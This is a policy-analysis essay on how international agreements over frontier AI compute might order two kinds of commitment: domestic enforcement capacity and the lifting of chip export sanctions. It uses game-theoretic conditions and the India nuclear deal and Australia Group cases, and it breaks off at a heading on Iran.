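# Enforcement at home and sanctions abroad: the order of commitments in international agreements on frontier AI compute

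## What do states exchange in an agreement on AI compute?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. In a compute agreement, states set rules on those chips, on the data centres, or on the size of companies' training runs. Researchers have proposed several such agreements. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so negotiators of an agreement that included both countries would have to decide how each government controls its own AI companies, what happens to the measures each has imposed on the other, and which of the two comes first.

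### Why agreements are built on compute

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. They use compute in training, when a model learns from data, and in inference, when someone uses the finished model. Compute is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reported that the training compute of notable systems had doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Developers paid for that growth because larger runs kept producing more capable models. A government that knows who holds large amounts of compute therefore knows roughly who could build a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

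Data and algorithms are much harder to govern than compute. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that can run only one company's job at a time.

Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, before cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run chips with the combined performance of some 10,000 H100s, but smaller sites may escape detection. The paper reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had located the buildings that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had searched only for large sites and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Satellite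 images also do not show what a data centre's computers are doing.

Someone who holds a chip can deny others its use, by disconnecting it if necessary, and chipmakers can refuse to ship chips. Sastry and colleagues call this excludability. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, excludability allows states to tie checks on compute to enforcement. The board adds that it also makes compute contested, since some states already use export controls to keep key hardware from others. Unlike engineering talent, chips are also easy to count, and their speed and memory can be measured.

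Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chip fabrication. TSMC also joins processor and memory into one package. These packages use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked type that feeds data to the processor fast enough for AI work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists three HBM producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared this with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

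It is less clear how long the supplier states' leverage will last. China has started to mass-produce its own lithography machines of the older deep-ultraviolet type, according to a source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). In October 2026, the Chinese memory firm CXMT was preparing limited output of a recent HBM generation, with 20–30% of its chips meeting specification against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian report that relays Reuters. A month later, no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Chinese extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines are further off, since the light source alone needs another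 three to five years before commercial use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The supplier states' leverage thus looks fairly safe for a few years and doubtful after that, which is a reason to trade it before it weakens.

Most computing poses no danger that would interest a treaty, so the rules need a lower limit. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies. A well-known example comes from US domestic policy. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required them to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The two numbers are related:

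10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

A cluster at the second threshold could therefore complete a run at the first in under two weeks if it worked at its theoretical peak, though real runs fall well short of that. Ten thousand H100s, close to the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find, perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second at peak and would need almost four months for the same run. The threshold is only a proxy for what a model can do, and Sastry and colleagues note that governments have to move it as algorithms and hardware improve.

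### Rules, verification and enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish three components of an international AI agreement: rules that define the commitments, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspections. For example, an agreement might forbid training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP without approval, create an agency to grant approvals, and require chipmakers to register every new chip as it leaves the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten count export controls among the technical mechanisms, which is reasonable, but a ban on sales can be either a measure that all parties have agreed on or one that a state imposes on another without its consent.

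Verification shows one party whether another is complying, while enforcement makes a party comply. A satellite can reveal an undeclared data centre but cannot close it. Export bans have the opposite weakness. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the US chip controls rely on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and to detect shipments that smugglers divert through third countries, but the controls provide neither ability.

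States verify one another's compliance, but a compute agreement would leave most enforcement to each government on its own territory. A foreign inspector might report that a company in Shanghai or San Francisco had exceeded the compute threshold, but it would ordinarily be up to the Chinese or American authorities to fine the company or cut its power.

### The two promises

The first thing a state can offer is enforcement capacity, meaning the legal powers, information, staff and penalties that make companies on its territory obey a rule. A state lacks this capacity if its regulator has no staff or learns of training runs only from press reports. Belfield grouped the requirements that governments were starting to place on AI companies in 2024 into four types. Companies would notify the government before a frontier run, describe their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud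 jobs, and share the results of safety tests. He suggested that a company which refused oversight should be barred from accumulating the chips for such a run. The other party to an agreement can observe much of this as it develops by reading the law, counting the inspectors and checking whether the regulator has ever stopped anyone.

The second offer is to give up unilateral sanctions. A unilateral sanction is a penalty that one state decides on its own to impose on another state or its firms to change their conduct. Giving up a sanction can mean suspending, rescinding or renouncing it. A government that suspends a sanction stops applying it for a time and may resume. A government that rescinds a sanction removes the rule but can still write a new one. A government that renounces a sanction promises not to use it again.

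A state can rescind an export control without giving up the power to impose another, as the United States did with the AI Diffusion Framework. This rule of January 2025 was meant to keep Chinese firms from getting access to advanced chips anywhere in the world, and it also put the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers that make up a trained model) under export control. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the underlying legal authority remained in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The paper also describes a later letter that required Anthropic, a US developer, to get a licence before passing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person worldwide.

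Renunciation is also harder to verify than suspension. Other states can confirm a suspension when chip shipments resume, but they can confirm a renunciation only after years of restraint, and a later government may still reverse it.

Each side may have to promise both to enforce limits at home and to lift its measures against the other. Washington would need the power to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to a threshold, and Beijing would need the same power over DeepSeek. China also has measures to give up. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review that argues against the US controls, mentions Chinese bans on critical minerals and rare earths in retaliation for them.

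### Sanctions and denial controls

Trading enforcement for relief makes sense only if good conduct can end the measure. A sanction can end this way, at least in principle, because the state that imposes it wants the target to do something. A denial control is an export control meant to keep a technology from a rival however the rival behaves. One can usually tell the two apart by asking what the target would have to do for the measure to end. If nothing the target does would end it, the measure is a denial control, and a state that lifts it abandons the policy's purpose.

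Writers describe the US chip controls on China, which began in October 2022, in both ways. Sastry and colleagues present them as denial, an attempt to slow a rival's technological progress, especially in military capabilities, by refusing it the most advanced compute. The Cairo Review essay rejects the policy but also describes its purpose as slowing China down. Belfield, who is far more supportive of the controls, also wrote in 2024 that they cut off all access to advanced chips.

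The controls look more like a sanction in proposals that offer to loosen them in return for something. Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not comply with international safeguards. A state could import advanced chips in quantity if its domestic AI regulation passed inspection, and would be barred from doing so if it failed, until it complied. He argued that this would at least give China a path to looser restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different bargain in a 2024 essay that The Cairo Review quotes. He wanted a coalition of democracies to block its adversaries' access to chips until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". They would have to give up competing with democracies, which is much more than enforcing a threshold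 at home. Even the Cairo Review essay treats part of the ban as negotiable, since it suggests reducing controls on inference hardware as a confidence-building measure.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. Sastry and colleagues, Belfield and the Cairo Review essay all treat the controls in force when each was writing as denial, while Belfield and Amodei would like to make the controls conditional. If that reading is right, China could build an excellent inspectorate and still get no chips unless the United States first attached a condition to the ban. The United States might do so only for some goods. For example, it could set conditions for selling older processors and keep withholding HBM, which the three producers still could not sell into China in November 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported.

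### Three possible orders

Suppose that a condition exists, and take two invented states. Corvia makes advanced chips and has banned their sale to Meldan. Meldan has three large AI companies and no regulator for them. Both governments want to stop any company from training above 10²⁶ FLOP without approval. Meldan is to set up an inspectorate with 200 staff and the power to cut off a data centre's electricity, which will take two years. Corvia is to license the sale of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and to renounce the ban. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

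Under the capacity-first order, Meldan passes its law, hires its inspectors and shows that they can halt an unapproved run before Corvia licenses any chips. Meldan's companies follow the new rules for two years without the 200,000 chips they would otherwise have bought, and Meldan has only Corvia's promise in return.

If relief comes first, the positions are reversed. Corvia lifts the ban the day the agreement is signed, in return for a promise that the inspectorate will exist two years later. By then, 200,000 chips have arrived in Meldan. If the inspectorate still doesn't exist, Corvia can stop the next shipment but cannot easily recover the chips already delivered.

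In a staged exchange, the two governments divide their promises into steps and take turns carrying them out. Meldan registers its large data centres, and Corvia licenses 25,000 chips. Meldan's law takes effect, and Corvia licenses 25,000 more. Corvia licenses another batch after the first inspections, and another after a demonstration that the inspectors can halt a run. If either government withdraws, the other has taken at most one step without getting one in return.

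Corvia will probably also ask for a snapback, a clause that quickly restores lifted sanctions if a party breaks the agreement. This is hard to reconcile with renunciation in the strict sense, because a state with a snapback has only promised not to use the measure except on agreed grounds. Renunciation is also hard to divide into stages. Corvia can license a quarter of the chips at one step, but it cannot easily renounce only part of the ban, so the renunciation will probably come in the last step, when Meldan has already done everything it promised.

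## Why does the order of the promises matter?

By the time Corvia has to renounce its ban, it already has what it wanted, and Meldan has nothing left to withhold unless it undoes its own work. Whoever performs first loses leverage. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The usual example is a supplier that builds a factory to serve a single customer, who then demands a lower price because the factory is useless to anyone else.

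Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, applies the idea to governments. A state may refuse to make an otherwise worthwhile investment because doing so would make it easier for another state to extract political concessions. Carnegie regards this fear as a central reason states fail to cooperate, and argues that international institutions most help the pairs of states that find cooperation hardest. The United States and China are plausibly such a pair.

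Either party can suffer from hold-up. Corvia might wait until Meldan's inspectors are at work and then also ask for a tariff cut, knowing that Meldan has already paid for the inspectorate and would rather concede more than lose the chips. If relief comes first, Meldan might take 100,000 chips and ask for further favours before it hires a single inspector. Meldan can dismiss its inspectors within weeks and Corvia can write a new ban about as quickly, but Corvia cannot easily get delivered chips back. The timing of deliveries therefore probably matters more to Corvia than the timing of any announcement.

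Three simple conditions show how much each party has to rely on the others. All the numbers in them are illustrative.

### Will the companies obey?

Suppose that a company in Meldan could gain g by training a model above the threshold without approval. Let e be the chance that the authorities stop the run and fine the company, and let F be the fine. A company that breaks the rule keeps g with probability 1 − e and pays F with probability e, so it expects to make (1 − e)g − eF. It obeys if that sum is zero or less, which means

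e ≥ g / (g + F)

With g = 100 and a fine of 25, the authorities have to stop violators with probability 0.8. With a fine of 300, a probability of 0.25 is enough. A government can therefore make up for weak inspection with heavy fines, until the fine exceeds what a company can pay.

The chance e depends on both how often inspectors detect violations and how often ministers act on their reports. If inspectors notice nine violations in ten but ministers act on only half of the reports, e is 0.45, which is enough with the higher fine and far too little with the lower one. If the authorities fine the company afterwards instead of stopping the run, and let it keep the model, the company compares g with the expected fine, eF. A fine of 25 then never deters it, however good the inspectors are, and a fine of 300 deters it only if e is at least one third.

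*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes a case from shipping that suggests how much the choice of rule can help. From 1954, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships went on discharging several times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the certificate. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. A port official can check a certificate, while few people witness a discharge in mid-ocean. A duty to register chips resembles the rule on tanks, and a limit on training runs is closer to the rule on discharges.

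### Will a state build capacity first?

Meldan's government has its own calculation to make before it hires anyone. Let k be what the enforcement capacity costs it, including salaries and the profits its companies forgo, let s be the value of the relief that Corvia has promised, and let p be the chance that the relief follows. Meldan builds first only if

p · s ≥ k

With k = 4 and s = 10, p must be at least 0.4. Hold-up can raise this minimum even if Corvia never openly breaks its promise. If Meldan expects Corvia to demand a further concession worth 3, the relief is worth only 7, and p must be at least 0.57. The minimum can also fall, because Meldan may want some control over its AI companies for its own reasons. If the inspectorate is worth 2 to Meldan even without an agreement, the relief has to cover only the remaining 2 of the cost, and p can be as low as 0.2.

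Corvia cannot raise p simply by threatening more. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* describes an "assurance dilemma" that faces any state coercing another. The target must believe that it will be punished if it refuses and spared if it complies, but the more credible the threat, the less credible the assurance. Suppose Corvia tightens its ban, which raises the value of relief, s, from 10 to 15. The new severity also convinces Meldan that Corvia means to hold it back whatever Meldan does, so p falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Then p·s falls from 4 to 3.75, and Meldan, which would have had barely enough reason to build its inspectorate under the milder ban, no longer builds it. With a pure denial control, p is close to zero, and no reasonable value of s will persuade the target to go first.

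### What can the threat of restored sanctions deter?

Once both sides have performed, the agreement lasts only as long as cheating does not pay. Let t be what Meldan gains from a violation that lasts one period, for example a year in which it quietly lets a company train above the threshold. Corvia detects the violation with probability q and restores its sanctions after L periods. From then on they cost Meldan s in each period (a cost per period here, whereas s in the last condition was the value of relief as a whole). Meldan gives less weight to losses that lie further ahead: it counts a loss one period away at a fraction δ of its full value, a loss two periods away at δ², and so on. The losses from period L onwards then add up to δᴸs/(1 − δ), and the threat deters Meldan if

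t ≤ q · δᴸ · s / (1 − δ)

With q = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and s = 10, the threat deters violations worth up to 45 if the sanctions return after one period. If they take eight periods to return, the limit falls to about 21.5. A snapback clause like the one in the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement is meant to keep this delay, L, short. Inspections would raise the chance of detection, q, but governments often resist them to protect their secrets.

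The formula assumes that restored sanctions stay in place permanently. If Meldan expects Corvia to lift them again after five periods, the limit at L = 1 drops from 45 to about 18. Earlier chip deliveries also weaken the threat, because a country with a large stock of recent chips can bear a new ban for some years. If the stock halves the harm from the ban in each period, the limit at L = 1 falls from 45 to 22.5, about the same reduction as the eight-period delay causes. Lifting sanctions first therefore exposes Corvia to a broken promise at the start and also reduces what it can threaten later, for as long as the chips remain useful.

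Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a similar condition from a model of two states that can each cheat on an agreement for a time Δ before the other notices. In his model, cooperation gives one state z and the other 1 − z per unit of time, cheating gives a, and c is what a state loses when both stop cooperating. States discount the future at a rate r. The state that receives z keeps the agreement if

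r · Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

and the same must hold for the other state with 1 − z in place of z. Take a = 2, c = 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year. An even split survives a detection lag of up to 6.9 years. If one state gets only 0.2, that state will cheat once the lag exceeds 5.1 years. Lopsided agreements need faster detection, because the state with the poor share has less to lose, and an order that leaves one side waiting for years is lopsided in just this sense.

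The size of the commitment also matters. Downs and colleagues give an example in which two states begin with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. To hold a cut of 5%, each state must be ready to punish cheating with two periods of higher tariffs. Larger cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. By their reasoning, a punishment is sufficient if the violator loses at least as much as it gained by cheating. The punishment does not have to be fair or match the harm to the other party for the treaty to hold.

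### Dividing the exchange into steps

Smaller steps reduce the trust that the first mover needs. Suppose Meldan thinks there is a probability p that Corvia will honour the whole bargain, and that otherwise Corvia will deliver nothing at all. If Meldan has to build everything first, it stands to gain s − k or to lose k. If the parties divide the bargain into n equal steps, Meldan finds out what sort of partner it has after the first one, and can lose only k/n. It goes ahead if

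p ≥ (k/n) / (s − k + k/n)

For a single step this gives the same 0.4 as before. Four steps lower it to about 0.14, and ten steps to about 0.06. During the Cold War, Charles Osgood proposed trading small moves, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, as Pauly recalls in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*.

Real steps are seldom equal. Much of the cost of an inspectorate probably comes at the beginning, when a government has to pass a law over the objections of its companies. If the first of four steps takes up 3 of the 4 units of cost, Meldan needs p = 0.33, hardly less than with no division. The last step is also a problem if it includes Corvia's renunciation and the renunciation is worth more than all the earlier shipments. Suppose the first three batches of chips are worth 1 each to Meldan and the last step, which includes the renunciation, is worth 7. If Corvia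 stops just before its last step, Meldan has costs of 4 and benefits of 3. With four equal batches worth 2.5 each, Meldan would have received 7.5 by that point and would still be ahead.

Game theorists have a more general objection to staging. Corvia makes the last delivery, but it has no reason to do so because it has nothing further to gain from Meldan. Meldan can foresee this and will skip its own last step. Corvia's previous delivery then becomes the final one, and Corvia has no reason to make that either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so two perfectly calculating governments would never start.

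Fearon attaches little importance to this effect, since it disappears under small changes in the assumptions, for example if the parties do not both know for certain which period will be the last. A compute agreement also need not have a last period. Meldan has to pay its inspectors every year and Corvia has to license chips every year, so each can always withhold something next year. The objection also assumes that a government will cheat as soon as it would gain from cheating, but officials who follow a treaty out of habit or a sense of obligation do not reason backwards from the last period.

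These replies work better for chip licences than for a renunciation, which Corvia makes only once. Fearon himself adds that threats to answer cheating in kind may fail when an exchange changes which side is stronger later, because the retaliation may no longer hurt by then. Chips could have this effect, especially if the buyer uses them to develop better chips.

### Why do states break agreements?

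All this assumes that a state decides to violate an agreement. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think that states rarely break treaties on purpose. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every commitment, so bureaucracies tend to follow a rule once it exists. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they generally accept that the law binds them. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes look for three other causes: the text was ambiguous, the state lacked the capacity to keep its promise, or the changes the treaty required took longer than expected.

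Chayes and Chayes's point about capacity applies directly to compute. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water bound only governments, since only governments test nuclear weapons, and every government can refrain from testing. A treaty to reduce sulphur dioxide by 30% requires the state to change the behaviour of the power companies and drivers who produce the gas. For that it needs a law, detailed regulations, scientific judgment and money, and Chayes and Chayes stress that building such an apparatus is not a mechanical task. A limit on training runs would likewise require states to regulate private actors. It would also be open to honest disagreement, for instance over whether several shorter runs on the same model count as one.

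Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties but deny that this shows punishment is unnecessary. They compare states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose treaties they can keep. Downs and colleagues ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and find that many well-kept agreements were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where cooperation did deepen, as in world trade, enforcement grew with it. Any party to a dispute could veto retaliation under the old trade rules, whereas the World Trade Organization,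 which succeeded them, authorises retaliation unless all members agree to reject it.

Neither side has settled the matter. Chayes and Chayes offer general compliance as a working assumption and say that nobody can verify it statistically. Downs and colleagues concede that three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War were deep and contained little enforcement, which they attribute to the collapse of the Soviet system, and they present their cases of cheating as counterexamples, not as typical. Some of the evidence also supports the opposing side. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Soviet Union built early-warning radars up to 400 kilometres inside its border, although the missile defence treaty required them to be on the periphery of its territory. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the plainly illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres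 from the nearest border. The ambiguous text and the lack of a penalty both contributed. The tanker case is also mixed, because the ports needed the ability to check certificates as well as the power to detain ships.

For a compute agreement, much depends on where negotiators set the threshold. If it is above anything companies plan to train, the agreement is shallow and may need only a competent regulator. If it is below the next generation of models, compliance would cost companies a great deal, and the punishment account looks stronger.

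Neither account includes an explicit order of promises, but we can infer one from each. If states fail for lack of capacity, Meldan should build its inspectorate first, with money and technical help from Corvia, because threats cannot make it do what it is not yet able to do. Corvia could renounce its sanctions early, since compliance did not depend on them, but it should hold back large deliveries until someone in Meldan can supervise the companies that receive them.

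If states fail to comply because they aren't punished, the inspectorate again comes before relief, but Corvia should give up its own measures last, and only once the agreement has penalties that would hurt a violator as much. The history of trade gives this some support. Between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the trade body, and some of the scholars whom Downs and colleagues cite credit this unilateral pressure with bringing about the stronger common procedure. Both accounts therefore put the inspectorate in place before the chips move, but they disagree about when Corvia should renounce its own measures. In the first account it can do so early and lose little, while in the second renunciation is dangerous and should come last.

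### Bargaining over the order

Corvia and Meldan may disagree about the order even if both prefer any order to no agreement, because putting capacity first favours Corvia and putting relief first favours Meldan. Fearon argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation begins with a dispute of this kind. States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and agreeing is often harder than enforcing. In the world trade talks of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only just before the US negotiators' legal authority ran out.

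He models the dispute as a war of attrition, in which each side bears the cost of having no agreement and waits for the other to give in. Let the better of two possible deals be worth x to the first state and the worse one y, with the values reversed for the second state, and let c₁ and c₂ be what each loses per year without a deal. In the equilibria where the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

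(x − y) / (r · [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the states discount the future at a rate r of 10% a year. The expected delay is one year, and the chance of settling within the first year is about 63%. If r falls to 2%, so that both states care much more about the future, the expected delay grows to five years and the chance of settling within the first year falls to 18%. Patience strengthens the threat of restored sanctions, as explained under the third condition, but it also makes both governments hold out longer for the order they prefer, because they will live with the result for longer.

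Fearon interprets the early Cold War this way. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Dulles was willing to bear the cost of an arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to yield first. A government that expects its lead in chips to last has the same reason to wait. If it expects to lose that lead within a few years, waiting uses up much of the time in which it could have benefited from a deal.

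The result holds only if there are just two possible deals. When the parties can also offer compromises, Fearon finds that bargaining theory gives no clear answer, and a staged exchange is an obvious compromise between the two pure orders. His argument still bears on what should come first. States that expect to be unable to detect cheating have no reason to bargain seriously, so the two sides would need a means of detection they both accept before either makes its promise, or at least when they take the first small steps. Because permanent terms give both sides more reason to hold out, a suspension that they renew every year or two should be easier to agree on than a renunciation. Corvia and Meldan could begin with the suspension while the inspectorate grows, although Meldan would then be building something lasting in return for relief that Corvia could let lapse at the next renewal.

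## Did sanctions end when the other side performed first?

Real governments have had Meldan's worry. India, Iran, China and many of the states that joined the treaty banning chemical weapons did much of what foreign governments asked before those governments changed the sanctions or export controls against them. All of them then had to wait to see whether relief would come and how long it would last.

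### India and the nuclear suppliers

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main sellers of nuclear material responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export rules by consensus. From 1992 the rules allowed members to sell reactors and uranium only to states that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, meaning inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states were exempt. India could have met the condition only by giving up its weapons, which no Indian government would do, so in practice the ban was a denial control.

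The United States changed the condition in July 2005. President Bush offered Prime Minister Manmohan Singh civil nuclear trade in return for steps that let India keep its nuclear weapons. India would separate its civil facilities from its military ones, open the civil ones to the IAEA, and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and control its exports of sensitive technology. In the *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Bush promised to ask Congress to change US law and to work with allies on the international rules. He could not promise more because Congress and the other supplier countries had to make those decisions.

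India had already taken one of the steps. In May 2005 its parliament had passed a law that made it a crime to export goods or know-how for weapons of mass destruction without permission, and the joint statement welcomed it. India needed such a law anyway, because in 2004 the UN Security Council had adopted Resolution 1540, which *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes as the first international legal duty on states to maintain export controls. The part of the bargain that most resembled Meldan's inspectorate was therefore probably the easiest for India.

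Separating civil from military reactors was harder. In its March 2006 plan, India offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014, and kept the right to decide which future reactors were civil. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) recorded that both sides had agreed not to constrain the country's strategic programme. The Arms Control Association reported that Singh had already told parliament the same. Critics thought India had conceded too little. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington research institute, quoted an earlier argument that the trade ban was needed to reward the states that had given up nuclear weapons. By that standard, India should have dismantled its enrichment and reprocessing plants and opened every reactor.

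Congress then wrote the order of events into law. Under the Hyde Act of December 2006, the president could bring the bilateral agreement into effect only after India had produced a credible separation plan and finished negotiating its safeguards agreement, and after the suppliers had agreed to an exemption. Going first weakened Singh's government. Its left-wing allies withdrew their support in July 2008 because it was taking the safeguards agreement to the IAEA, and it narrowly survived a confidence vote. The IAEA's board approved the agreement on 1 August.

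In a mild case of the hold-up problem, some suppliers now asked for more, including an automatic end to trade if India tested again. Their August meeting ended without a decision and left in place a ban that RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) counted as 34 years old. India restated its existing commitments on 5 September. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the suppliers adopted the exemption by consensus the next day. Congress approved the bilateral agreement within a month, and the two governments signed it on 10 October.

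*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists seven commitments and actions by India, only some of which were complete. India had set up an export control system, matched its control lists to the suppliers' own, and obtained the IAEA board's approval of its safeguards agreement. But it had only decided to separate its facilities in phases, and only committed to signing the Additional Protocol. The safeguards agreement entered into force in May 2009, eight months after the waiver, and the protocol in July 2014. India did perform first, but mainly by passing laws and making decisions, and much of the practical work came after the waiver.

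The checking was also uneven, because the IAEA would inspect the reactors while the suppliers themselves judged everything else on the list. Their text describes India's export controls as "capable of effectively controlling transfers" but cites no inspection of them.

The exemption has lasted, although it covers only peaceful trade with facilities under safeguards. If any supplier thinks circumstances require it, the group must meet and act under its guidelines, under which members may agree to stop deliveries. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Singh (2008) welcomed the decision as the end of a "technology denial regime", which was premature for unilateral measures. The joint statement of 2005 had mentioned removing some Indian organisations from the Entity List, the US register of foreign bodies that need special export licences, but India's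 main nuclear weapons laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, stayed on it until January 2025.

### The chemical weapons treaty and the Australia Group

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its Article VII sets out the clearest duty to build enforcement capacity in any of the four cases. Each party must extend the treaty's bans to the people and companies on its territory, back the bans with criminal penalties, and set up a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). To do this, governments have to supervise a private industry, as they would under a compute agreement.

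Many of the states that negotiated the treaty already faced export controls on chemicals. Australia and 14 other countries had begun to coordinate these controls in 1985, after a UN investigation found that Iraq had obtained ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons from several western states. Their informal association, the Australia Group, keeps common lists of goods that members export only with a licence. According to Brockmann, non-aligned governments argued that the convention's Article XI, on economic and technical development, would not allow such barriers.

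On 6 August 1992, in the last weeks of the negotiations, the group's members offered as a concession to review their restrictions "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties that fully complied with the convention, according to a September 1993 editorial, *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The editorial called the group a stop-gap and predicted that once the treaty had created enough confidence, surveillance of the trade would be sufficient and measures that inhibited it could be removed.

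The members were already moving towards keeping their export controls. In November 1992 Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told Parliament that the group would check its work against the convention but that Britain would seek to keep effective controls, according to Hansard (1992). In December the participants agreed that the group had a "continuing and important role", as the Australia Group reported the following year. The Australia Group (1994) reaffirmed the 1992 pledge and argued in the same statement that export licensing fulfilled a duty under the convention's Article I never to help anyone make chemical weapons. Shortly before the convention entered into force, the Australia Group said effective export controls would "remain an essential practical means" of meeting the convention's obligations.

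Five years after the treaty took effect, the Australia Group's members extended their controls to intangible transfers of knowledge, according to the Acronym Institute's report on their 2002 meeting. In June 2026, almost 34 years after the pledge, 42 countries and the European Union were still coordinating their controls through the group (Australia Group, 2026).

The members have a serious defence. They promised relief only to states in full compliance, and joining a treaty does not prove compliance. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Syria also failed to cooperate with the OPCW's inspectors and lost some of its rights under the convention. Many other parties were slow to perform for more ordinary reasons. In 2003 the convention's parties had to adopt an action plan because a large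 share of governments still lacked complete national laws, as Chayes and Chayes would have predicted. The controls are also licensing rules, so a buyer with a peaceful purpose can usually still get the goods.

But the pledge also gave states no way to earn relief. It set no date for the review and named nobody to decide which parties complied fully. The OPCW can inspect plants at short notice, and a government cannot refuse its challenge inspections, but its findings did not trigger any change in the group's controls. A country with good laws and a clean record could not present them to anyone and ask for the controls to end.

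It could instead try to join the group. The membership criteria that Brockmann lists include good standing in the weapons treaties, an effective export control system, and penalties that the government is willing to enforce. These criteria test enforcement capacity, but meeting them does not guarantee entry, because the existing members decide by consensus. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. A state can also declare that it follows the guidelines without joining, but this gives it no automatic right to membership, and Brockmann suggests that some governments see it as second-class status. By 2025 only Kazakhstan had made such a declaration.

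Resentment of the Australia Group has continued since the negotiations ended. During the 1990s and 2000s, many developing countries came to see the group as incompatible with the aims of disarmament, according to The Trench's *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*. China took up the complaint at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted its resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Every member of the Australia Group voted against them or abstained, while Kazakhstan voted for all three. Chinese negotiators would therefore have this history in mind in any talks on chips, and would have reason to ask who decides that China has complied and what must happen on the day of that decision.

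### Iran and the snapback

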